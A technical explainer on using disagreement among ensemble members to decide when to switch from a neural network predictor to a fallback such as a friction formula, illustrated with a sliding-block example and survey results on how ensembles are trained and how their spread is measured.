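# Ensemble variance as a signal for switching from a learned model to a fallback

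## The decision between a learned model and a fallback

Ensemble-based switching is a way to decide, for each input, whether to rely on a neural network. Engineers train several networks on the same task and run all of them on each new input. The system uses the average of the outputs if they are close together, and otherwise switches to a fallback, such as a physics formula, an older controller with a good record, or a person. Researchers have tried versions of this in robotics, weather modelling, molecular simulation and medicine. Much of its appeal is that it doesn't require collecting examples of failure first. Its main weakness is that it treats disagreement between the networks as a sign that they are wrong, which is true in some settings but not in others.

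### A block, a network and a formula

Take a robot arm that shoves a block across a floor and has to predict how far the block will slide before friction stops it. One way to get the number is a neural network trained on a few thousand recorded pushes, with a camera image and the speed of the push as input and the distance as output. The other is a line of school physics:

d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed at which the block leaves the arm, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is the friction coefficient, which someone has to measure beforehand for this pair of surfaces. A block that leaves at 0.5 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.3 slides 4.2 cm.

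The *learned predictor* is the trained network, or the average of several networks, whose output the designers would like to use. The *fallback* is the formula the system uses when the learned predictor is judged unreliable. The *gate* is the rule that picks between them for each input.

A gate is worth building only if neither option is best everywhere, and there are good measurements of this for pushing. Kloss, Schaal and Bohg (2017), in *Combining learned and analytical models for predicting action effects from sensory data*, compared a neural network with a friction-based formula on recordings of real pushes. Their formula is more elaborate than the one above and also predicts how the object turns. When the network was trained on about 190,000 examples, all at a push speed of 20 mm/s, and tested on similar pushes, its error in predicted translation was 17.4% of the average movement, against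 18.95% for the formula. The network's error was only slightly lower, but it worked from depth images, while the formula received exact positions and contact points. With only 2,500 training examples, the network's error was 33.6%.

The network did worse on faster pushes. As test speeds rose to 150 mm/s, its error in predicted rotation climbed to more than 88% of the error from predicting no movement. The formula also got worse, but by less. It assumes a push too gentle to accelerate the object, and above about 50 mm/s objects can keep sliding after the pusher has lost contact. The formula's accuracy also depends on its friction parameter. Translation error rose to 23.9% when the parameter was one and a half times its true value, and to 35.6% when it was three times.

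If the learned predictor's error e_L(x) and the fallback's error e_F(x) on input x were both known, the gate could simply pick the predictor with the smaller error. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) points out, for a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block, that neither error is available until the block has stopped, and by then it may have fallen off the table. Comparing a prediction with the camera frame that followed is informative, but this is possible only after the robot has taken the step, and a planner needs an error estimate while it is still comparing imagined steps.

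In *Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025), a robot has only one chance to strike a puck towards a goal outside its reach, because it cannot recover the puck if the shot goes wrong. Friction does not show in an image, so the robot first pokes the puck to estimate it. Because estimates can be checked against the true friction value only in simulation, the robot strikes once the uncertainty of an ensemble of estimators falls below a threshold. It succeeded in 90% of attempts after less than 1.2 seconds of poking on average. The rival methods either succeeded in at most 40% of attempts or had to be retrained in simulation for each new object.

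An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and each network is a *member*. The *spread*, or "disagreement", is the variance of the members' predictions for one input. The spread is small if five members predict slides between 4.0 and 4.4 cm, and large if their predictions range from 2 to 9 cm. The system cannot compare e_L with e_F, so the gate compares the spread with a threshold, which it can do in time. It keeps the learned predictor if the spread is below the threshold and otherwise uses the fallback. The spread may carry information about e_L but carries none about e_F, so the gate can switch to a fallback that is even worse than the learned predictor.

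Signals other than ensemble variance can also determine when to use a fallback. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, model the bounce of a ball off a racket with a collision formula plus a correction from a neural network. They multiply the correction by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the input moves away from the nearest cluster of training data, so that far from the data only the formula remains. This method uses no ensemble and hands over gradually, but the reasoning is much the same. Engineers can also train a gate directly on examples of past error.

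### Misses and false alarms

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is keeping the learned predictor when it is wrong, as when the system uses a prediction of 4 cm and the block slides 9 cm. A *false alarm* is switching to the fallback when the learned predictor is right. If the fallback is the friction formula, a false alarm makes the prediction less accurate, though only slightly on slow pushes. If the fallback is a person, a false alarm takes up that person's time, and people will soon stop responding if the gate calls them too often.

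Both drawbacks appear in *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), which uses this kind of switch. An ensemble of networks, trained to imitate demonstrations, moves a robot arm through chemistry-lab tasks, and a rule-based controller takes over when the variance of the proposed movements stays high. In simulated pick-and-place with five networks, the switch raised the success rate from 63.7% to 98.3%. Inserting a vial into a rack was less successful, with a best result of 68%. The switch clearly missed some failures in this task. A vial could end up slightly askew in the rack, where the arm could not recover, without the variance ever crossing the threshold.

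In the lifting task, the rule-based controller also sometimes took over at a bad moment, when its own movement tipped the object. So even a justified switch can do harm if the fallback has to start from an awkward position. This problem arises with a physical controller but not with a fallback that is just a formula for sliding distance.

### Where the error comes from

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so it would remain even for someone who knew the process completely. A block pushed the same way a hundred times will stop in slightly different places. Ensemble members trained on plenty of such pushes all learn the average distance, so their predictions agree, and the spread between those predictions doesn't reflect the scatter in where the block stops.

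Scatter that looks like noise can be partly predictable. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, studied runs of 2,000 nominally identical pushes on each of four surfaces. The block's end positions varied widely and sometimes fell into separate clusters. However, its orientation on the table had drifted as the robot dragged it back after every push. Most of the scatter followed a nearly fixed relation to this starting orientation, because friction on these surfaces depends on direction. A network could learn that relation if the orientation were among its inputs, but would otherwise have to treat the variation as noise.

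In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the kind of model and the features it receives.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, such as too little relevant data. Suppose the recorded pushes ran from 0.1 to 0.4 m/s and the arm now pushes at 1 m/s. Many curves fit the recorded pushes about equally well but give different predictions outside that range. Recording some pushes at 1 m/s would show which curves are accurate at that speed. The ensemble's spread is meant to reveal this source of error.

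*Model inadequacy* is the error that remains because no network of the chosen kind can represent the true relation. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from uncertainty about a model's parameters, because more data reduces parameter uncertainty but only a more capable model reduces inadequacy. For example, the block's sliding distance grows with the square of its speed, so a network that can produce only a straight line cannot fit it. With pushes spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s and μ = 0.3, the best-fitting line, which more pushes would not change, gives 5.7 cm at 0.5 m/s, where the true value is 4.2 cm, and 14.2 cm at 1 m/s, where the true value is 17.0 cm.

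Every member of an ensemble of such networks ends up close to that same line. Abbas and colleagues point out that, with enough data, the members may agree on the best parameters available to them. Model inadequacy is also a lack of knowledge in a loose sense, but it needs its own name here because the spread can show the error at untested speeds but not the error of the straight line.

### A red block and a waxed floor

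Conditions also change after training. An *input shift*, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in which inputs x (image and push speed) occur, while the same input still leads to the same outcome y (distance). For example, if somebody paints the block red, the images no longer resemble any in the training set and the network's output may be wrong, but the block slides exactly as far as before. The formula has no term for colour, so its prediction doesn't change.

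A *rule shift*, or concept shift, occurs when the same input leads to a different outcome. For example, suppose someone waxes the floor and the wax isn't visible in the image. The block still leaves the arm at 0.5 m/s, but the wax halves the friction coefficient, so the block slides 8.5 cm instead of 4.2 cm. Khan and Šiljak classify a change of lighting in their own tests as input shift and a slippery floor as rule shift.

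Waxing the floor makes the fallback wrong too. With the old μ, the formula still gives 4.2 cm, so a gate that switched to it would replace one wrong number with another until someone measured the friction again. Ordinary wear can also cause a rule shift. For two of the plastics in their data, Ma and Rodriguez attributed the scatter that orientation did not explain to surface wear from hundreds of pushes, which changed the friction while the robot was still collecting data.

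### What the method takes for granted

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a method for keeping robots safe while they learn, states that ensemble members converge to identical predictions where there are data and disagree elsewhere. Every member had to fit the same sort of recorded pushes, so their predictions have little room to differ near those pushes. Farther away, predictions depend on accidents of training that differ between members, such as the random starting weights and the resample of the data.

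Turning this into a gate takes two assumptions.

1. Members differ where data is thin.
2. Errors occur where members differ.

The networks in an ensemble can disagree where they have no training data, but they don't have to. Five networks of the same design, trained on much the same pushes at speeds up to 0.4 m/s, may all extrapolate in the same way. Their spread at 1 m/s is then small even though they have no data at that speed.

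The second premise has to hold in both directions. If members differ where their average is right, the result is a false alarm, and if they agree where they are wrong, as the straight-line networks do, the result is a miss. Khan and Šiljak identify a further premise that users of the method seldom state, that novelty in the world must appear as novelty in the input. The red block meets that condition, but the waxed floor does not, at least until the block starts to move in a way that the camera can detect.

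Jones and colleagues hypothesize that disagreement is linked to error. Their simulated runs gave this some support, because the variance was lower in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. This evidence covers three tasks with one robot. The mathematics of ensembles doesn't guarantee that the link holds for other tasks, so it has to be checked for each application.

### From the bootstrap to robot planning

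The statistical idea behind ensemble variance is older than the networks it is now applied to. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, estimated how much a quantity such as the median would vary from sample to sample when only one sample is available. He drew new samples of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputed the quantity on each. Fitting a prediction rule to each resample shows how much a prediction depends on which data happened to be sampled.

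Neural network ensembles began as a way to reduce error on new data, which Hansen and Salamon (1990) did in *Neural Network Ensembles* by combining similar networks. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied the networks' disagreement in its own right. They defined the "ambiguity" of an ensemble as the variation of its members' outputs, averaged over unlabelled data. Because the definition uses no true answers, the variation is available before the outcome is known, when a gate must decide. Krogh and Vedelsby had other uses in mind, including estimating an ensemble's error on new data and choosing which examples to learn from next.

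Ensembles of deep networks followed in 2016 and 2017, with work by Ian Osband and colleagues and by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Chua, Calandra and colleagues combined these ideas for robot planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). They trained five networks, each on its own bootstrap resample, to predict the next state of a simulated robot, and treated the networks' disagreement far from the data as epistemic uncertainty. On the half-cheetah benchmark, which simulates a running robot, their planner needed an eighth as much data as a leading method that had no predictive model.

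Chua and colleagues used the uncertainty in planning, not to decide when to drop the model. Another method from 2018, stochastic ensemble value expansion, came closer to switching. It predicts several steps ahead with an ensemble and gives less weight to prediction lengths at which the members disagree. Restricting each weight to zero or one, and specifying a fallback for when it is zero, would turn the method into a switch.

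## Training the members: resampled data and random starting weights

Members of an ensemble can differ in their training data and random starting weights, and the classic method varies both. With 2,500 recorded pushes of the sliding block, an engineer would apply it as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample. Pick one of the 2,500 pushes at random, copy it into a new training set, and put it back. Repeat until the new set also has 2,500 entries.
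2. Set the weights of a fresh network to small random numbers.
3. Shuffle the resample and divide it into small batches.
4. For each batch, compare the network's predictions with the recorded distances and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops improving.
6. Save the network and go back to step 1 for the next member.

The random choices in steps 2 and 3 come from a number called the *seed*. Two members with the same data but different seeds start from different weights and go through the data in different orders. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended five members as a default. The members don't depend on one another, so five machines can train them at the same time, but the total computation is still five times that of one network.

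### The two usual losses

Step 4 needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The simplest choice for a quantity such as distance is the squared error, added up over all pushes n:

Σ (yₙ − μ(xₙ))²

Here xₙ is the input, yₙ is the recorded distance and μ(xₙ) is the network's prediction. A network trained this way outputs a single number, with no estimate of how much the outcome varies.

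The alternative is to give each network a second output, σ²(x), which estimates the variance of the outcome for that input. The loss then treats the recorded distance as a draw from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). For one push it is, apart from a constant,

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction in the second term but increases the first term. The sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar pushes σ² settles near the average squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two losses on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The ensemble trained with the Gaussian loss gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of networks trained on squared error.

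In principle, σ² covers the aleatoric uncertainty and the spread between members covers the epistemic part. In practice the division is less clean, because the average squared error includes systematic mistakes as well as real scatter. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly over a range where the data have almost no noise. Their ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and gave a high estimate of noise and a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty in that range, when the reverse was correct. A gate that uses only the spread would miss such an error, but one that uses σ² might catch it.

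### Why many practitioners gave up resampling

A resample leaves out more than a third of the data on average. With N pushes in the data, a single draw misses a particular push with probability 1 − 1/N. A resample consists of N independent draws, so it misses that push with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. On average, a resample therefore contains 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the distinct pushes. For the 2,500 pushes here, that is roughly 1,580, and duplicates fill the other 920 places.

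Resampling makes the members' predictions vary more where data are scarce, which is useful for a gate. If the data include hundreds of pushes at around 0.2 m/s, every resample has plenty of them and the members make similar predictions. If there are only three pushes near 0.4 m/s, about one resample in twenty has none of them and others have several copies of one, so the predictions differ more.

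However, deep networks generally get better with more data, and each member's resample leaves out more than a third of it. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) measured the effect on image classification. They trained ensembles with different starting weights on the full data, ensembles with the same starting weights on different resamples, and ensembles that combined the two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a single network classified 77.1% of test images correctly. Four networks with different starting weights reached 80.7%, four with different resamples 78.4%, and the combination 79.0%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, resampling lowered one network design's accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 58.9% for a single network and 64.1% for five with different starting weights.

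Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the missing examples. To rule out the duplicates as the cause, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the training set, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that resampling made their results worse. They trained every member on all the data and relied on the random seed to make the members differ. This can work because the loss of a neural network has many low points, and different starting weights lead to different ones.

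Resampling may have hurt because it left each member with fewer distinct examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from resampling over simpler methods.

These experiments mostly tested the members' average prediction, but a gate depends on their spread. Suppose two ensembles predict the tosses of an unfamiliar coin. In the first, every member gives heads a probability of 50%. In the second, half the members give heads 100% and half give it 0%. Both average 50%, so scoring single tosses cannot distinguish them, even though the first has no spread and the second has the most possible. Scoring several tosses of the same coin together can distinguish them, because the second ensemble implies that every toss will land the same way.

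Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, raise this objection to the study by Nixon and colleagues, and add that it used small ensembles and data with little noise. They scored predictions for several inputs jointly. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, resampling still added nothing to a well-tuned ensemble. They then gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, which made those classes much noisier than the others. With these labels, leaving out a random 10% or 25% of the images for each member clearly improved joint predictions. Sliding blocks could well have similarly uneven noise, for example if the outcomes of fast pushes vary more than those of slow ones.

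Dwaracherla and colleagues also show that the seed has no effect in linear regression. The loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any starting weights, so an ensemble whose members differ only in their seed has no spread. Relying on the seed makes sense only for models with many solutions, such as deep networks.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the data

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the contributions of the data and the seed separately. They studied classifiers, which output probabilities, and used *mutual information* instead of variance. Mutual information is the entropy of the members' average probabilities minus the average entropy of each member's probabilities. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The mutual information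 is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

Let p be the probabilities from a network trained on resample D with seed s, and let E_D and E_s stand for averages over resamples and seeds. The bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

I_total = I_resampling + I_seeds

I_resampling = H(E_D E_s p) − E_D H(E_s p)

I_seeds = E_D [H(E_s p) − E_s H(p)]

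The seed part is the disagreement among networks trained on the same data with different seeds. The resampling part is the disagreement that remains between resamples after averaging predictions over seeds.

Estimating both parts takes an ensemble of ensembles. For three of their four tasks, Jain and Bates made 25 versions of the training set and trained 25 networks on each, plus 25 on the original data, for a total of 650 networks per task. For ImageNet they used ten instead of 25. In the main experiments they gave each example a random importance instead of drawing true resamples, so that no example dropped out entirely. For each task they then fitted a line through the origin relating the resampling part to the seed part across the test examples. A slope of 0.11 means the resampling part was on average about 11% as large as the seed part.

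| Task | Training examples | Part of the network with random starting weights | Slope, reweighted examples | Slope, true resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | all of it | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | all of it | 0.30 | not tested |
| AG News (topics of articles) | 120,000 | final layer | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | small network on top of a pretrained one | 0.66 | 0.61 |

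The seed contributed more than the data in every case. An ordinary ensemble, trained on the full data with different seeds, reproduced the seed's contribution well. Its values were about 84% to 98% as large, and it ranked the test examples in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97). Jain and Bates conclude that such ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

They capture less of it for the skin lesions, where a slope of 0.66 means the resampling part is about 40% of the total. This suggests that an ensemble that varies only the seed leaves out more when data are scarce, as they often are in robotics. But dataset size can't be the only reason. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 2,500 images, the slope rose only to 0.21, and ImageNet has a higher slope than CIFAR-10 with 25 times as many images. The networks for skin lesions and news articles used the same pretrained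 components in every member, which left less for the seed to vary and may account for much of their higher slopes. An engineer with a few hundred examples and a pretrained network has good reason to measure both parts of the variance before leaving out resampling.

Jain and Bates also prove a theorem about the total. As the training set grows, the bootstrap estimate approaches the mutual information from an exact Bayesian calculation, which would weigh every possible setting of the network's weights by how well it explains the data. Besides some technical conditions, the proof assumes that:

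- the training examples are independent draws from the same source;
- some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, so there is no model inadequacy;
- only one setting does so;
- training comes very close to the best-fitting weights.

Jain and Bates admit that the second and third assumptions look doubtful for deep networks. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. The experiments also count against the assumptions. If training always ended near a single best setting, the seed would hardly matter, but it produced most of the disagreement in all four tasks. The argument for varying only the seed therefore rests more on the measurements than on the theorem.

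Jiménez and colleagues make a similar division for regression but conclude, less reassuringly, that methods which capture only the randomness of training understate epistemic uncertainty. Leaving out resampling also affects how the estimate changes as data accumulate. In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to label the nodes of graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. As the graphs grew, epistemic uncertainty fell further in ensembles that combined resampling with different seeds than in standard ensembles. If the spread doesn't shrink as the learned predictor improves, a gate with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms.

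### Randomised prior functions

Resampling the data or changing the seed does not guarantee that members will disagree where there are no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the example of a program that learns by trial and error and has so far received a reward of zero everywhere. Every resample of its experience contains only zero rewards, so all members may predict zero even for places the program has never visited.

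Their remedy is to build each member k from two networks and add their outputs:

prediction of member k = f_k(x) + p_k(x)

The network p_k is the *randomised prior function*. Its random weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only f_k so that f_k + p_k fits the data. Suppose the block slides 1.5 cm after a push at 0.3 m/s. If p_k gives 4.0 cm for that push in one member, training brings f_k to −2.5 cm. If p_k gives −1.0 cm in another member, training brings f_k to 2.5 cm. Both members then predict 1.5 cm. No pushes were recorded at 1 m/s, so the data don't directly constrain the sums there, and the two members' predictions can be far apart.

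For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on targets with fresh random noise added. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and their spread far from the data depends partly on how large the engineer makes the outputs of p_k. The absolute size of the spread therefore means little by itself.

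Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned this scale for each problem, trying values from 1 to 30 on ordinary CIFAR-10 data, and found that prior functions clearly improved joint predictions. In their experiment with wrong labels, prior functions made almost no difference, but resampling helped. An ensemble can use both, since prior functions are meant to create spread where data are absent, and resampling creates it where data are noisy or sparse.

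### Why cross-validation folds are not a substitute

Many medical imaging groups already have several trained networks from five-fold *cross-validation*, in which the data are divided into five parts, or folds, and five networks are trained, each on four folds and tested on the fifth. This is the default in nnU-Net, a popular program that trains networks to outline organs and tumours in scans. The five networks can be treated as an ensemble, but their disagreement may not reliably measure epistemic uncertainty.

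*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in image segmentation. Ten described their method as a deep ensemble, which usually means networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, but seven of those ten had trained their networks on different folds of the data.

A drawback of using folds is that each network trains without a different fifth of the data. If an unusual anatomy appears in only one fold, the network trained without that fold may disagree with the other four. This disagreement comes from a gap in that network's training set and is weak evidence of what a network can learn from the full data. A bootstrap resample also leaves examples out, but it has a statistical interpretation because it keeps the original size and imitates drawing a new dataset.

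Kirscher and colleagues trained both kinds of ensemble on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina, all of which several experts had outlined. The two kinds drew about equally accurate outlines. The ensembles whose members all trained on the same data were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Their average calibration error on a 100-point scale was 16.7 versus 19.3 on the MRI scans, 18.3 versus 19.6 on the CT scans, and 17.9 versus 19.9 on the retinal photographs.

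The evidence is weaker on whether disagreement identifies failures, which is what matters most for a gate. Kirscher and colleagues ranked cases by disagreement and measured the average error of the remaining cases as they removed the most disputed ones. The same-data ensembles had slightly lower (better) scores on all three datasets (9.3 against 9.7, 4.4 against 4.6, and 5.5 against 5.7), but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the CT scans and retinal photographs, the fold ensembles were better at showing where experts disagreed. Neither kind was consistently better on images from a new hospital or an unusual group of patients. Kirscher and colleagues recommend same-data ensembles for deciding which cases to refer to a person, but their calibration results support this more firmly than their failure-detection results do.

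### Differences that help and differences that hurt

Ideally, the members would disagree only where their average is wrong. No training method can target this directly, because that would require knowing in advance where the errors will be.

Separate random starting weights do at least produce members that differ. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that such networks end up in different regions of low loss, while several methods that need less computation take all their members from around a single solution and get very similar predictions. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines a method whose members share most of their weights and differ only by scaling factors. In a test with four small networks on handwritten digits, the members hardly disagreed, even on inputs unlike the training data, while four separately trained networks disagreed substantially.

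Engineers can also make members differ by adding a reward for disagreement to the loss. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers to test four such rewards, along with penalties for disagreement, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. With three large networks on ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

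Abe and colleagues trace the harm to predictions that were already right. A large classifier is correct and confident on most images. If all members give the right class a probability near 100%, they can disagree more only if some of them lower that probability. Most of the images on which the reward created strong disagreement were ones an ordinary ensemble classified correctly, so a gate using this disagreement would raise false alarms.

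The finding doesn't carry over directly to the sliding block. A predicted distance can be too high or too low, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large networks can benefit from forced disagreement when they predict quantities instead of classes. But that result concerns the accuracy of the average and doesn't show that the extra spread appears where the average is wrong.

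Abe and colleagues also compared more than a thousand ensembles and found that the most accurate ones consisted of the strongest individual networks, even though these disagreed little. Better members may therefore give a gate less disagreement to use as a signal. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that disagreement, however it is measured, adds little to an ensemble's ability to recognise data unlike its training set.

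*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, recommends testing whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. For the sliding block, that would mean recording some pushes at 1 m/s, keeping them out of the training data, and checking whether the members' predictions for them differ.

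## Computing the spread, and how noisy it is with few members

Suppose five members predict how far the block will slide after one push, and their answers are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.5 cm. The mean, 2.1 cm, is the learned predictor's output. The members differ from it by −0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 cm, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.22 cm². Dividing by four, one less than the number of members, gives a spread of 0.055 cm². For M members with predictions μₘ(x) and mean μ̄(x), the formula is

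s²(x) = Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))² / (M − 1)

The square root, 0.23 cm, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the prediction. A gate switches to the fallback in the same cases with either number, provided the threshold is converted too.

Most of this spread comes from one member's prediction of 2.5 cm. Without it, the other four predictions would have a spread of 0.0067 cm², about an eighth as much.

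### Other ways to measure the same disagreement

Some authors divide by M instead of M − 1, which gives 0.044 cm² here. As a group, the members are closer to their own mean than to the mean of all the networks the same training procedure could have produced, and dividing by M − 1 corrects for this on average. Dividing by M gives, on average, half the true variance with two members, 80% of it with five and 99% with a hundred.

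The choice between dividing by M and M − 1 matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and measured disagreement in random subsets of them. Disagreement rose with subset size. They divided by M, which produces such a rise by itself, because the M − 1 version has the same average for every subset size. An engineer who divides by M and later adds members would see more fallbacks at the same threshold, although nothing about the predictions had changed.

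A gate can also use the largest difference between any two members:

d(x) = max |μᵢ(x) − μⱼ(x)|

In the example, the largest difference between any two predictions is 0.6 cm, between 1.9 and 2.5 cm. This measure is cautious because one outlying prediction can trigger the fallback. It also increases, on average, as members are added, and changing the divisor does not correct this. If the predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the largest difference averages 1.7 cm among three members, 2.3 cm among five and 3.1 cm among ten.

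### Separating the spread from the members' noise estimates

Members trained with the Gaussian loss also output a noise estimate, σₘ²(x). The law of total variance combines the two outputs, as Gillis and Trappenberg and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) set out:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

The first term is the average of the members' noise estimates and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the spread, computed by dividing by M, and represents epistemic uncertainty. If the five noise estimates average 0.30 cm², the total is 0.30 + 0.044 = 0.344 cm². Someone deciding how close to the table's edge the block may stop needs the total. The second term is more useful for a gate that falls back to the friction formula, because switching to the formula won't make the block's stopping point any less random.

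As the rapidly oscillating curve showed, σ² can absorb systematic mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the Gaussian loss can make such mistakes persist. Each training correction to the predicted mean is proportional to the error divided by σ². If a network fits a region badly at first, it gives that region a large σ², which makes the corrections there small, so the region can stay badly fitted.

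In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues combine both outputs in a single measure. Their ensemble predicts the next state of a simulated robot. For each pair of members, they calculate a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, and then average over the pairs. They chose this form because it has an exact formula for Gaussian distributions and is quick enough to calculate at every predicted step.

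If all members give the same noise variance σ², the divergence between two members whose predictions differ by Δ is Δ²/(8σ²). The squared difference averages 2s² over all pairs, so the whole measure equals s²/(4σ²). With the example's spread s² of 0.055 cm², it is 0.046 if σ² is 0.30 cm² and 4.6 if σ² is 0.003 cm². Dividing by σ² is sensible if σ² really is noise, because a disagreement of a few millimetres matters more when identical pushes end within half a millimetre of each other. But if σ² includes systematic error, dividing by it weakens the warning where the network fits badly.

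### When the prediction is a class

Some learned predictors choose between classes, for example whether the block will stay on the table or fall off. The usual counterpart of the spread is then the mutual information already described,

I(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ(x))

where pₘ is member m's set of probabilities, p̄ is their average and H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric part.

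The same gap between two members' predictions can produce different mutual information, depending on where the probabilities lie. If two members give the block a 40% and a 60% chance of falling, their mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they give 0% and 20%, it is 0.11 bits, nearly four times as much. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related known criticism, that members that are all unsure, but in different ways, can disagree considerably and still produce a low score.

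McAfee and Barnes instead compute the variance of each class's probability across members and add up these variances. This gives 0.02 for both pairs. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) discusses another option, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members. It is 0.12 bits for the first pair and infinite for the second, because one member gives zero probability to a class to which the other gives a nonzero probability. A gate based on this divergence could react strongly to a class that hardly matters. The choice of formula therefore determines which disagreements count, and a threshold set for one formula is meaningless for another.

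Mutual information also has an upper limit, which Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* to be log M, where M is the number of members. With five members the limit is 2.3 bits, reached when each member is certain of a different class. Total uncertainty over a thousand classes can reach almost 10 bits. Aldomà and colleagues warn that the score can therefore level off, so that mildly and extremely unfamiliar inputs get similar values.

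### Several outputs at once

Robots and simulators usually predict more than one number. For the block, these might be the distance it slides and the angle it turns. The simplest method is to calculate the variance of each output and add them up:

S(x) = s₁²(x) + s₂²(x) + … + s_D²(x)

The sum of the variances depends on the units. If the members' predictions have a variance of 0.055 cm² in distance and 4 square degrees in angle, the sum is 4.055 and the angle accounts for almost 99% of it. In millimetres and radians, the same variances are 5.5 and 0.0012, and the distance accounts for nearly all of the sum. The units chosen for storing the data could therefore make a gate insensitive to either output.

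Engineers commonly avoid this by dividing each output by its standard deviation in the training data. If the standard deviation is 3 cm for distance and 10 degrees for angle, the two terms become 0.055/9 = 0.006 and 4/100 = 0.04. This removes the units, but it magnifies outputs that barely changed during data collection, whether or not they matter for the task. Dividing by the error the task can tolerate avoids that problem. If the block may be 1 cm or 20 degrees off, the terms are 0.055 and 0.01, so the distance counts for more.

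Adding variances also ignores correlations between the outputs' errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* gives an example from car design. Five networks predicted air pressure and friction at every point on a car's surface, and drag is a weighted sum over those points. One estimate of the standard deviation of drag combined the variances at the points as if they were independent. The other, which computed drag from each network's full prediction and took the standard deviation of the five results, was 15 to 22 times as large, depending on the body style.

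This is because a network that predicts too much pressure at one point tends to do the same at neighbouring points, so the deviations add up, whereas the first calculation assumes they cancel. A gate should therefore calculate the quantity its decision depends on, such as the block's distance from the edge of the table, separately for each member, then take the spread of those values. In the drag study, though, the larger standard deviation was not clearly better at identifying the cars with the largest drag errors.

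### How far off the variance of five members can be

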